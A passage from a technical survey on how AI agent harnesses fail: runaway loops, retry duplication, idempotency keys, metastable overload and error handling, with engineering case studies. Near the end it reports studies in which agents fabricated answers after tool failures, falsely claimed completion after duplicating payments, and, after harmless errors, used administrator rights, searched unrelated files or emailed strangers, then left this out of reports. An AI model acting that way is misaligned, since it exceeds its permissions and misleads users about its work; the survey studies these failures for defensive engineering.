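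The 68 cases are defects that the researchers found in source code. They don't report whether any of these loops failed to stop in actual use, or how often that would happen. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but this is not an estimate of how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many loops IAL-Scan missed. The researchers looked for missed cases by giving the code to a coding agent and to a plain language model, and confirmed seven loops that IAL-Scan had not reported. However, they checked only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not the other 6,285.

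The filter's results also vary, with three runs on the same candidates keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. The scan covers only Python projects built on the eight frameworks, and it deliberately excludes agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code's structure.

### The $47,000 story

The best-known account of a runaway agent loop involves four agents doing market research. Two of them, an analyzer and a verifier, supposedly sent each other requests for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The story has circulated since November 2025, and many articles about agent costs repeat it as fact.

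There is no good evidence that the incident happened. PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls on agents' tool calls, repeats the story in *Runaway Tool Loops* but says it could find neither a named company nor a conventional incident report. It adds that the various first-person posts seem to go back to a single author. These caveats are more credible because PolicyLayer has a commercial reason to believe the story.

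The figures are also inconsistent. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia's retelling, describes an 11-day run but lists four weeks of spending: $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. These add up to $25,658, not $47K. The growth is also too fast for the mechanism described. If two agents exchange messages at a steady pace and resend the whole history each time, the total cost grows at most with the square of time, so weekly spending should rise no faster than 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. The reported figures rise as 1 : 7 : 49 : 145. Something else would have to be multiplying the work, such as new conversations constantly starting, and neither account mentions it.

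Hou and colleagues confirmed 14 agent-to-agent chats that had no turn limit, so this type of fault does occur. But the $47,000 figure shouldn't be used as evidence of what such a fault costs.

### What each kind of limit misses

A harness can limit steps, time or money, or it can try to detect that the agent has stopped making progress.

| Limit on | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
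| Steps | A maximum number of rounds | Harm within the allowance; work done inside tools or by other agents |
| Time | An end by a known moment | Fast loops; a stuck call, if the code only checks the clock between steps |
| Money | A maximum bill | Side effects that cost almost nothing to request |
| Lack of progress | An early end to some loops | Loops that vary their wording |

Step limits are the simplest and most common way to stop a loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as the typical range. This is too low for some work, since more than half of the runs took over 50 steps in all four combinations of model and harness that Kumar and Pandey studied. But a cap of 50 still lets the refund agent refund the same kettle dozens of times, so the shop also needs a limit on the side effect itself, such as one refund per order.

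Time limits have a similar weakness, since a loop that sends one payment per second can send 600 before a ten-minute limit stops it. If the code checks the clock only at the start of each round, as in the ten-line harness at the beginning, a model call that never returns will also hang the agent, however short the limit is.

A budget is the most direct protection against a large bill. The harness should reserve the cost of a call before making it, as PolicyLayer recommends. Anhaia's sample code adds up the cost after each response, so it can exceed the budget by one call, or by 50 calls if 50 agents share the budget and run at once. The shop also has to leave room in the budget for normal variation in cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive attempts at a coding problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest attempts at the same problem.

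Progress detectors can stop a loop long before it reaches a fixed limit. The simplest check for identical tool calls. Fan and colleagues' harness counts consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments, reminds the model after five, and stops the run after eight identical failures. Changing any argument or alternating between two calls resets the count. Anhaia's detector handles alternation because it records every call in the conversation and stops at the second match, but it would also stop an agent that repeatedly checks whether a delivery has arrived. *DeLoop* (2026) uses a better definition for this purpose, in which a repeated call is a loop only if it also returns the same result.

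None of these detectors would catch the shop's reviewer if it repeated a demand in different words. "Please add the receipt number" and "The reply still lacks proof of purchase" are the same demand, but a program that compares exact text treats them as different. The detector would therefore have caught the $47,000 loop on the second round only if the verifier's requests were exactly the same, but Anhaia claims it would have done so because the verifier kept sending "effectively the same" request.

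Measuring similarity helps a little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags an agent's reasoning as stagnant when consecutive passages have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The reviewer's two demands share only "the" out of 11 distinct words, so their similarity is 9%. A lower threshold would catch more rewording but would also flag normal work, since an agent that edits a file ten times writes ten similar messages.

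An agent can repeat steps and still complete its task. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated when the agent had already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. This happened in 159 of the 334 tasks in three test environments, and the agent completed 24 of those 159. A rule that stopped every run at its first repeated step would have stopped all 24 of these successful runs.

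Some systems only warn the model. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a detector that finds stretches of broadly similar behavior and adds a note to the context suggesting a different approach. *CANDID* (2026) asks the model that may be stuck to confirm that it is in a loop. These measures may well rescue some runs, but neither is an effective stopping limit because both depend on the model's output.

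It therefore makes sense to use a progress detector to save time and a fixed limit on the whole task to guarantee that the run stops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends running all of these checks independently and counting a run as successful only if it ended because a check confirmed that the goal had been met. When a detector finds a stalled run, the harness saves its state and passes it to a person or a supervising program. In the lost-receipt example, an employee gets the complaint after three rounds and can approve the refund.

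### Knight Capital and the 737 MAX

Ordinary software can produce both kinds of fault, a loop exit that stops working and a limit that covers only one round. Both caused disasters before anyone built agents from language models.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because its software didn't stop sending orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router filled a customer's "parent" order by sending smaller "child" orders to the market until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old part of the router, called Power Peg, used a counter of completed shares to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power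 Peg.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician didn't install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, the old Power Peg code on that server began sending child orders and received no signal that they had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

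Knight had limits, but none could stop the router. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to any control that could block new orders. The main monitoring tool relied on a person watching the screen, and it didn't display the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

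Unlike most agents, which let the model decide when to stop, Power Peg had a stopping condition written in ordinary code, and that condition still failed once the information it needed stopped arriving. An agent's harness has the same weakness if it keeps sending payments until a tool result confirms the refund. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would have worked even with the counter missing.

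The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software had a limit on each activation but not on the number of activations. It was meant to adjust how the plane handled when its nose was too high relative to the airflow, by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers the first crash, Lion Air flight 610.

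Each MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees. If a pilot countered it with the electric trim switches on the control column, the software reset and activated again five seconds later if the sensor still showed the nose too high. On the Lion Air plane, the only sensor MCAS used read about 21 degrees too high, so the condition for another activation remained true.

The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations without correction were enough to reach its limit. During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement. On the final flight, the first officer's corrections were too small, and each one reset the software so it could activate again. The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault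 and survived by switching off the stabilizer's electric motor after 12 activations.

The missing limit was one of several causes. KNKT also criticized the reliance on one sensor, the lack of information for pilots and the maintenance of the aircraft. Boeing's redesign addressed the repeated activation directly. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review, FAA (2020), the new software allows one activation each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots' trim switches can no longer reset it. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the plane with the column alone, regardless of what moved the stabilizer to that point.

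The refund agent's permission rule has the same gap as the original MCAS. The rule requires an employee to approve any single refund above $100, but the agent could issue ten $60 refunds on one order without approval. The shop could close the gap in the same two ways, by allowing only one refund per complaint and capping the total the agent can refund on any order.

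## Retries that repeat actions or multiply requests

Even a retry with an effective bound can repeat an action that already succeeded, or add requests to a service that is already overloaded.

### A lost reply

In the earlier kettle example, the refund was paid twice because the harness stopped waiting too soon. A longer wait doesn't help if the provider pays the $60 but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The harness records a network error, and if it sends the request again, the provider pays a second time.

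The error doesn't show what happened to the first request. There are three possibilities:

- The request never reached the provider, so the harness has to send it again.
- The provider carried it out and the reply got lost, so a retry pays twice. The harness can avoid this by checking the payment record first.
- The request is still in progress. A check finds no refund, the harness retries, and both payments then go through.

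Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that an agent can't rule out by checking that a request is still in progress unless it knows the longest possible delay. Until a late request takes effect, every check returns the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually retries every lost request will therefore also retry any request that is late enough. Waiting before checking helps only partly. When Li's simulated delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking got only 84% of runs right.

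The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, such as the unique refund number suggested earlier. The harness sends the same key with every attempt, and the provider returns its stored result if the key arrives again, so a retry is safe in all three cases. But keys expire. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) assumes that the provider keeps them for 24 hours, after which reusing a key no longer makes a retry safe.

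A uniqueness rule can give the shop similar protection for records in its own database. Cockroach Labs' *Why Agent Loops Fail in Production* (2026) shows an insert command that does nothing if a row with the same identifier already exists.

### Keys for requests and keys for actions

Ordinary retry code sends an identical request each time, so a program can compute the key from the request itself. It uses a hash, a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute their key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the time period. Their code reuses the key for its own retries. But if the model receives an error and makes the call again, it writes a new request, possibly in different words:

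| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 4417 | 4417 |
| Amount | $60 | $60 |
| Reason | "Kettle arrived broken" | "Refund for damaged kettle" |
| Key from the whole request | a3f1 | 9c07 |
| Key from order and amount | 52be | 52be |
| Key from the intended action | complaint-812-kettle | complaint-812-kettle |

If the key is computed from the whole request, the provider treats the second call as a new refund and pays again. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by computing the key only from fields that the tool's designer selects. This works in the example above, but it can still allow duplicate refunds or block valid ones. If the model adds $6 for postage on its second attempt, the key changes and the customer receives both $60 and $66. If the customer bought two $60 kettles in one order and both broke, the keys match and the provider blocks a refund that the customer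 is owed.

A key tied to the intended action doesn't depend on the wording of the model's request. The harness creates the key when it first accepts the refund, saves it before sending anything, and attaches it to every attempt. If the model then generates a $66 request under the same key, a provider that follows Stripe's rules, as Li's simulated billing service does, rejects the request because the amount has changed.

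The harness still has to distinguish a retry from a new action. This is easy for the shop, which can allow one refund per item and name the key after the item. It is harder for an agent that sends emails, since a user may want to send two similar messages to the same person.

Models are not reliable enough to manage the keys themselves. When every tool in Li's test accepted keys, agents caused no duplicates in the 432 retries that reused the original key. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt that had no key, and 68% of these caused duplicates. In two more, the model made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies on a retry.

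The wording of a prompt can also affect which key a model chooses. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

### How often agents duplicate actions

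Li ran 25,930 tests in which agents billed customers, posted announcements and started software deployments on simulated services. Most tests included a deliberate fault, and Li used a hidden record to count the actions that took effect. When the reply to a completed request got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked before retrying. The rate was 56% when the request was still in progress and 74% when the network delivered the request twice. These are rates after a fault, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in normal use.

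Li also added a harness layer that retried failed requests up to three times without informing the model, as many network libraries do by default. The table shows how often each agent completed its task with no duplicates after a fault:

| Model | No hidden retries | Hidden retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 51% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 59% | 48% |

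This is strong evidence that harness code can make an unchanged model unsafe. Hidden retries also removed most of the difference between the models, because the duplicate payment happened before the model could check.

However, switching between complete harnesses made little difference. Li ran the same models in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and a minimal harness, and they duplicated actions in 26% to 30% of cases. These harnesses caused almost no duplicates after a lost reply, so they probably don't resend those requests on their own. Li also gave them all the same tools and instructions, which removed some of the usual differences between them.

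Accepting keys on every tool had a much larger effect, reducing duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so users may not notice the duplicates.

A key prevents a second payment but doesn't show whether the first one happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by crashing a harness partway through actions and replaying its requests. The simpler versions repeated an action in 117 of 200 cases, while the full version, with saved records and keys, never did. Xu then turned off the step that looks up the outcome after a crash. The harness still repeated no actions, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the kettle example, the customer would get at most one refund, but the agent couldn't tell them whether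 it had gone through. The full version also handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

### How attempts multiply

Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the harness makes at most *n* attempts. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

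1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*).

If every attempt fails, the number is simply *n*.

Agents often have several layers of retries, and the number of attempts multiplies across layers. Suppose the payment provider is down. The shop's network library tries each request 3 times, the code around the refund tool calls the library up to 3 times, and the model calls the tool up to 5 times. One refund can then produce 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 requests.

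| Chance that a request fails | Expected requests with one layer of 3 attempts | Expected requests with all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 9.91 |
| 100% | 3 | 45 |

Extra retry layers add almost no requests when failures are occasional, so nobody is likely to notice them in normal operation. They have their full effect only during an outage. Even then, the trajectory would show only five failed tool calls, not the 45 requests behind them. If the provider carried out every request and only the replies got lost, the customer could receive $2,700 for a $60 kettle.

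Programmers can create these layers by accident. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) points out that LangChain4j, a framework for building AI applications, already retries some model calls. A programmer who wraps such a call in a general-purpose retry library gets one retry loop inside another. A gateway between the application and the model's provider may add a third loop.

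Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, found nested retries in Crewroom, a harness he built. Its request code could make up to three attempts in each of six rounds, for a total of up to 18. Joshi recommends limiting the total time and number of attempts across all layers, from the first failure until an answer arrives.

The formula is less accurate when one failure makes the next more likely. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this for agents, whose failed attempts stay in the context and can lead to further errors. In an overloaded service, retries raise the failure rate.

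### Overload that outlasts its cause

In a *metastable failure*, a temporary problem overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the problem is gone. Retries are a common cause. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term.

Suppose a payment service can handle 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. Each client waits two seconds for a reply and makes up to three attempts. The service handles requests in order, including those whose senders have given up. The service then stops for ten seconds and recovers completely.

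| | No retries | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests waiting when the service recovers | 800 | 1,920 |
| Requests arriving per second | 80 | 240 |
| Change in the queue per second | −20 | +140 |
| Outcome | The queue clears in 40 seconds | The queue keeps growing |

With retries, a new request waits about 19 seconds behind the 1,920 others. Its sender gives up after two seconds and tries again, so the 80 new requests per second become 240. The service works at full capacity, but every reply arrives too late to be useful. Limiting the queue's length might not help, because clients would also retry the rejected requests.

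The service can recover only if it receives fewer than 100 attempts per second. The operators can switch off retries or cut original requests below 33 per second, which is less than half the normal load. If the clients were agents that made 45 attempts per refund, three refunds per second would keep the service overloaded.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 likely metastable failures from hundreds of public incident reports. These included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Most of the 21 failures lasted hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of them, although this share may be too high because retries were one of the signs the researchers looked for. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by reducing the load, for example by rejecting requests.

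This can happen even when no component is faulty. Three attempts per client and an 80% load on the service are reasonable on their own. Huang and colleagues note that operators choose to run systems in this vulnerable range because leaving more capacity idle would be inefficient.

### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

*Exponential backoff* makes each wait longer than the last, such as one second, then two, then four. It usually works best with *jitter*, a random change to each delay that prevents many clients from retrying at the same moment. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a test where 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup model provider that allowed only 15 per minute. When the rejected requests all retried after exactly two seconds, they kept using up the limit. Exponential backoff with jitter solved the problem.

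Few programmers seem to use jitter. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) examined 113 retry settings in popular Python projects and found that only one randomized its delay and 31% had no delay at all. The settings came from 23 projects, so they may not represent software in general.

Backoff spreads attempts over time but doesn't reduce their number. If 80 new requests arrive every second and each is attempted three times, the payment service still receives 240 requests per second once the delays have passed. A *retry budget* limits retries to a share of normal traffic. With a 10% budget, the service would receive at most 88 requests per second, so its queue would shrink.

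A *circuit breaker* stops sending requests to a service after too many have failed, and tries again later. In the example, a 30-second break would let the payment service clear 3,000 waiting requests.

Mehan and Saluja compared these methods in a simulated chain of five services. When 60% of requests failed at three of the services, 55.4% of requests succeeded without retries. Three retries with backoff and jitter reduced this to 41.5%, while a retry budget that adapted to the failure rate kept it at 54.9%, about the same as with no retries. Simple formulas can greatly overestimate the extra load. The formula predicted 10.3 times the normal traffic, but the simulated services received only 1.34 times as much, mostly because full queues turned requests away.

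All three defenses can fail when an agent has another way to attempt the same action. The shop's network code can recognize its own retries, but it treats a new tool call from the model as a new request. The backoff delay therefore restarts at its shortest value, and the call is counted as normal traffic in the retry budget.

A circuit breaker usually covers only one service. Suppose the breaker blocks the payment provider after a refund times out, and the agent also has a tool for issuing store credit. The model may reasonably give the customer $60 in credit, even though the refund went through. The idempotency key can't prevent this, because the two systems don't share a record of keys. Switching tools can also overload the second tool, as happened to the backup provider in *ContinuityBench*, although there the software, not the model, made the switch.

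The harness can avoid these problems by tracking the intended action across all tools. It would give complaint 812 a single limit on attempts. After the time-out, it would mark the refund as "outcome unknown" and block both refunds and store credit for that complaint until it confirms whether the first payment went through.

### Retry bugs in ordinary software

Programmers had trouble writing correct retry code long before they built agents. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, studied 70 retry bugs in eight widely used Java applications. The bugs fell into three groups of similar size:

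| What the code got wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to retry | 36% | Hive, a data system, restarted tasks that had been canceled |
| When to retry, or how often | 33% | A negative setting in HDFS, a file storage system, allowed endless retries |
| How to retry | 31% | In Spark, a data-processing system, an old attempt and its retry changed the same record, and the job got stuck |

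The cancellation bug would be especially dangerous in an agent. If a user presses Stop and the harness treats the interruption as a temporary error, it may carry out the action the user was trying to prevent.

In 45% of the cases, the code retried by putting the failed task back in a queue or returning to an earlier stage of a process. These retries are harder to find by reading the code than a simple loop.

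Ordinary tests rarely catch these bugs because the errors that trigger a retry almost never occur during testing. Nearly 10% of the applications' tests ran code that could retry, but at most 0.5% deliberately caused a temporary error. Stoica and colleagues built a tool called Wasabi that adds such errors to existing tests and also searches the source code using conventional program analysis and GPT-4. It found more than 100 previously unknown retry bugs. The modified tests found 42 and the code search found 87, but both methods found only 20 of the same bugs.

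## Error handling and what the model is told about a failure

When an operation fails and the harness doesn't retry it, the harness has to put something in the context. The model gets no other information about the failure, so what the harness includes or leaves out can determine what the agent does next.

### One failed command in four designs

Suppose an employee asks an agent to move 40 photos of broken kettles into a new folder called `refunds`. The model requests `mkdir refunds` to create the folder, but the command fails because the disk is full.

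The most dangerous kind of harness hides errors from the model. A programmer can build one by accident, because Linux commands send normal output and error messages through separate channels. For example, `mkdir` prints nothing when it succeeds, so if the harness passes on only the normal output, the model receives an empty result whether the command succeeded or failed.

A careful model then continues with `mv photo-01.jpg refunds`. Since the `refunds` folder doesn't exist, this command renames the photo to `refunds`. The next command gives the second photo the same name, which overwrites the first. Renaming needs almost no disk space, so all 40 commands succeed, and the harness accurately reports each success. The agent tells the employee that it has moved all 40 photos, but only the last one still exists.

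If the harness returns the raw error instead, the model receives "cannot create directory 'refunds': No space left on device". It now has no reason to move the photos, so they are safe. But the message doesn't list the workarounds the shop would accept. The model may repeat the command, as often happened in Gemini-CLI, or delete old files to make room, possibly including the shop's backups.

A harness can also return a structured explanation:

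```
status: failed
result: folder "refunds" does not exist; no photos moved
cause: disk full, so trying again will not help
next step: tell the employee; do not delete files to make room
```

The model will probably report the problem, but the explanation is only text, so it can't prevent a deletion. Someone also has to write an explanation for each kind of error, and a wrong one can be worse than none. For example, if the harness sent this explanation after a failure halfway through the move, "no photos moved" would be false.

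In the fourth design, the harness ends the run and sends the error to the employee, so the agent can't delete anything after that. But `mkdir` also fails harmlessly when the folder already exists, and an agent that stopped at every such error would finish few tasks. It makes sense for the harness to explain an error to the agent if the agent can work around it within its task, and to end the run if the next step needs somebody's permission.

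### Failures that look like successes

Something very similar happened to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who asked Google's Gemini CLI in July 2025 to move his files into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records that the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the moves overwrote all but one file. According to Gupta's analysis in an article in the AI Incident Database, he was using Windows, where the move command also renames a file if the destination doesn't exist.

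The accounts differ on why the agent missed the failure. The database describes a misinterpretation by the agent, while the agent wrote, in a message quoted by Slashdot, that the command "likely failed silently". An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence. What the harness returned for the folder command would be much better evidence, because it would show whether the model overlooked an error or the harness failed to report it.

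A *false success* here means a tool result that reports success for an operation that failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term for an agent's untrue claim that it has finished. Such claims made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld among agents that explicitly signal completion. A false tool result can lead an agent to make such a claim, but an agent can also make one when every tool result was accurate.

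False successes often start before the harness receives anything. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh and Gopalan, 2026) examined 15 scientific tools and found 91 cases in which a call appeared to work but information or functionality was missing. The problem was in the API in 52 of these cases, and in 25, a little over a quarter, it was in the wrapper code that connects the API to the agent, which is part of the harness.

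Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how much an error signal matters. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the result didn't support, or if it refused and gave a made-up reason, such as a policy. The table covers 86 questions for each type of failure:

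| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Error status: server error | 0% |
| Error status: time-out | 0% |
| Success status, cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Success status, no data | 8.1% |
| Success status, needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Success status, outdated information | 18.6% |
| Success status, garbled value | 23.3% |
| Success status, value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

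Across the six types with a success status, 18.8% of answers were dishonest. The status wasn't the only difference, because a garbled value, unlike an error message, gives the model something to repeat. The fairest comparison is probably between an error and a result with no data, since neither contains a value. The gap between those two in dishonest answers is about 8 percentage points.

In longer tasks, agents also miss many failures that carry no error signal. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks and tested six models. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Both rates overstate how well the agents detected the injected faults, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without one. Some of those reports were due to errors produced by the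 test environment itself. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with faults ended in a confident fabrication, which began when the agent accepted bad data the first time it saw it.

Prompting the model to look for failures has had mixed results. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check each result, and it had no effect. The results probably differ because a model can see that "[REDACTED]" is not an account balance, but can't tell from a balance alone that it is 30% too high.

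The harness can catch some of these wrong values by checking results against rules that must hold. At the shop, for instance, the refunds on an order can't exceed what the customer paid. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a harness that makes such checks and withholds a result from the model if it keeps failing an exact rule. If the rule was learned from data and could be wrong, the harness passes the result on with a warning.

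### Ariane 5 and the distributed databases

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 shows that passing on bad data and stopping at an error can both be disastrous. On June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software tried to convert a number to a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which had a lower horizontal speed early in flight, and the calculation served no purpose after lift-off.

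The unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required for any software exception. It also sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which read the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The main computer couldn't switch to the backup unit, which ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier after hitting the same error.

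The board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup can handle, but not for a software error that would affect both units. The board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead.

Stopping is safe only if nothing gets worse while the system is stopped, or if something else can take over. The agent with the photos can stop safely because the photos stay where they are and the employee can move them. Stopping may not be safe for an agent that is halfway through moving money between two accounts.

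Errors that software detects and then handles badly are also a common cause of large outages. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. It classed 48 as catastrophic because they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Incorrect error handling played a part in only 25% of the other failures.

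In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only wrote it to a log. For example, the database HBase once failed to split a large section of a table into smaller ones, and the code only logged "split failed". HBase had removed its record of the old section without creating the new ones, so it lost the data. The photo example is similar, except that a model, rather than code, carried on after the error.

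In another 8% of the catastrophic failures, the code shut down the whole system over a minor error. In HDFS, a brief problem on the central server caused every storage server to shut down.

These percentages don't show how often error handling fails, because nobody files a report about an error that the code handled correctly. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

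### A realistic mix of tool faults

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with the kinds of faults that developers report. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The study used a program between the agent and its tools that could replace, alter or delay each result.

To choose the mix of faults, they collected discussions from 1,774 public projects that provide MCP tools. GPT-4o sorted 57,240 of these threads and classified 14,829 as failures. The researchers used the 13,824 whose type and duration were clear:

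| Fault | Share | What the program did to the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 71.2% | Returned an error message |
| Incorrect output | 13.7% | Replaced about a third of the words |
| No reply | 8.2% | Left the call hanging |
| Invalid output | 4.0% | Returned the wrong type of data |
| Delay | 1.5% | Waited 30 seconds |
| Minor mistake | 1.4% | Changed single characters in a few words |

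About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so once one began, it affected every later call in the run. The mix is probably harsher than normal operation, because people are less likely to report a fault that goes away by itself.

The experiment had 1,350 runs. It combined 25 tasks with two models, three agent stacks (the frameworks that supply the loop) and three conditions, and repeated each combination three times. In one condition the agents used their tools directly, in another the program passed everything through unchanged, and in the third it injected faults.

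With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still completed between 88% and 97% of these runs, depending on the model and stack, so someone who looked only at the completion rate would have missed most of the decline.

The score measures the quality of the answer, not safety. One agent told the user that it couldn't search for nearby places and offered to try another approach. A judge model gave it 0. Another agent converted units from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. By the definition of unsafe used here, the first agent failed without causing harm.

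gpt-oss-120B was no more robust to faults than gpt-oss-20B. Both kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, and the larger model completed 91.1% of the runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either. Both are also small open-weight models from one family, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models.

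The study offers only suggestive evidence that the harness matters. Agents built with LangChain lost the least. Agents using the loop from MCP-Bench, a set of tool-use tests, lost 0.93 points more than the LangChain agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.86. Those using OpenAI's Agents SDK lost 0.84 points more than the LangChain agents, but that interval includes zero. The MCP-Bench agents also made more tool calls and so encountered more faults, averaging 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain. All three harnesses passed error messages to the model, so the study can't show what happens when a harness hides them.

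The design of the loop seemed to affect what agents tried next. After a fault, MCP-Bench agents switched to a different tool 68% of the time. LangChain and OpenAI agents switched 33% of the time and more often stopped using tools and wrote an answer. In the MCP-Bench loop, the model writes a new list of tool calls every round, while the other two loops end as soon as the model produces only text.

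The researchers also read some of the larger model's reasoning in MCP-Bench runs. The model often guessed that it had made a mistake in the request and tried a variation, but it never worked out in these examples that the fault was permanent. A line such as "trying again will not help" would supply that information, although the experiment didn't test such a line.

### Accurate errors and unsafe workarounds

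An agent can also behave unsafely after an accurate error message. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) call this an *accidental meltdown* if the error is harmless and no attacker is involved. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file, and made something go wrong. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent took at least one action the researchers rated as medium or high severity. These actions included searching through unrelated files, using administrator rights to read a protected file, and emailing a stranger to ask for missing data.

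The agents left about half of this behavior out of their final reports. Under the same ratings, 406 successful runs without errors contained one medium-severity behavior and none of high severity.

The rate depended heavily on the error:

| Error | Runs with medium- or high-severity behavior |
|---|---|
| Website refuses because of too many requests | 91.7% |
| File requires administrator access | 89.4% |
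| Local file is missing | 80.6% |
| Agent lacks permission to read a file | 80.0% |
| Web page or file is missing | 69.5% |
| Web page arrives incomplete | 14.4% |
| Program needs software that isn't installed | 10.6% |

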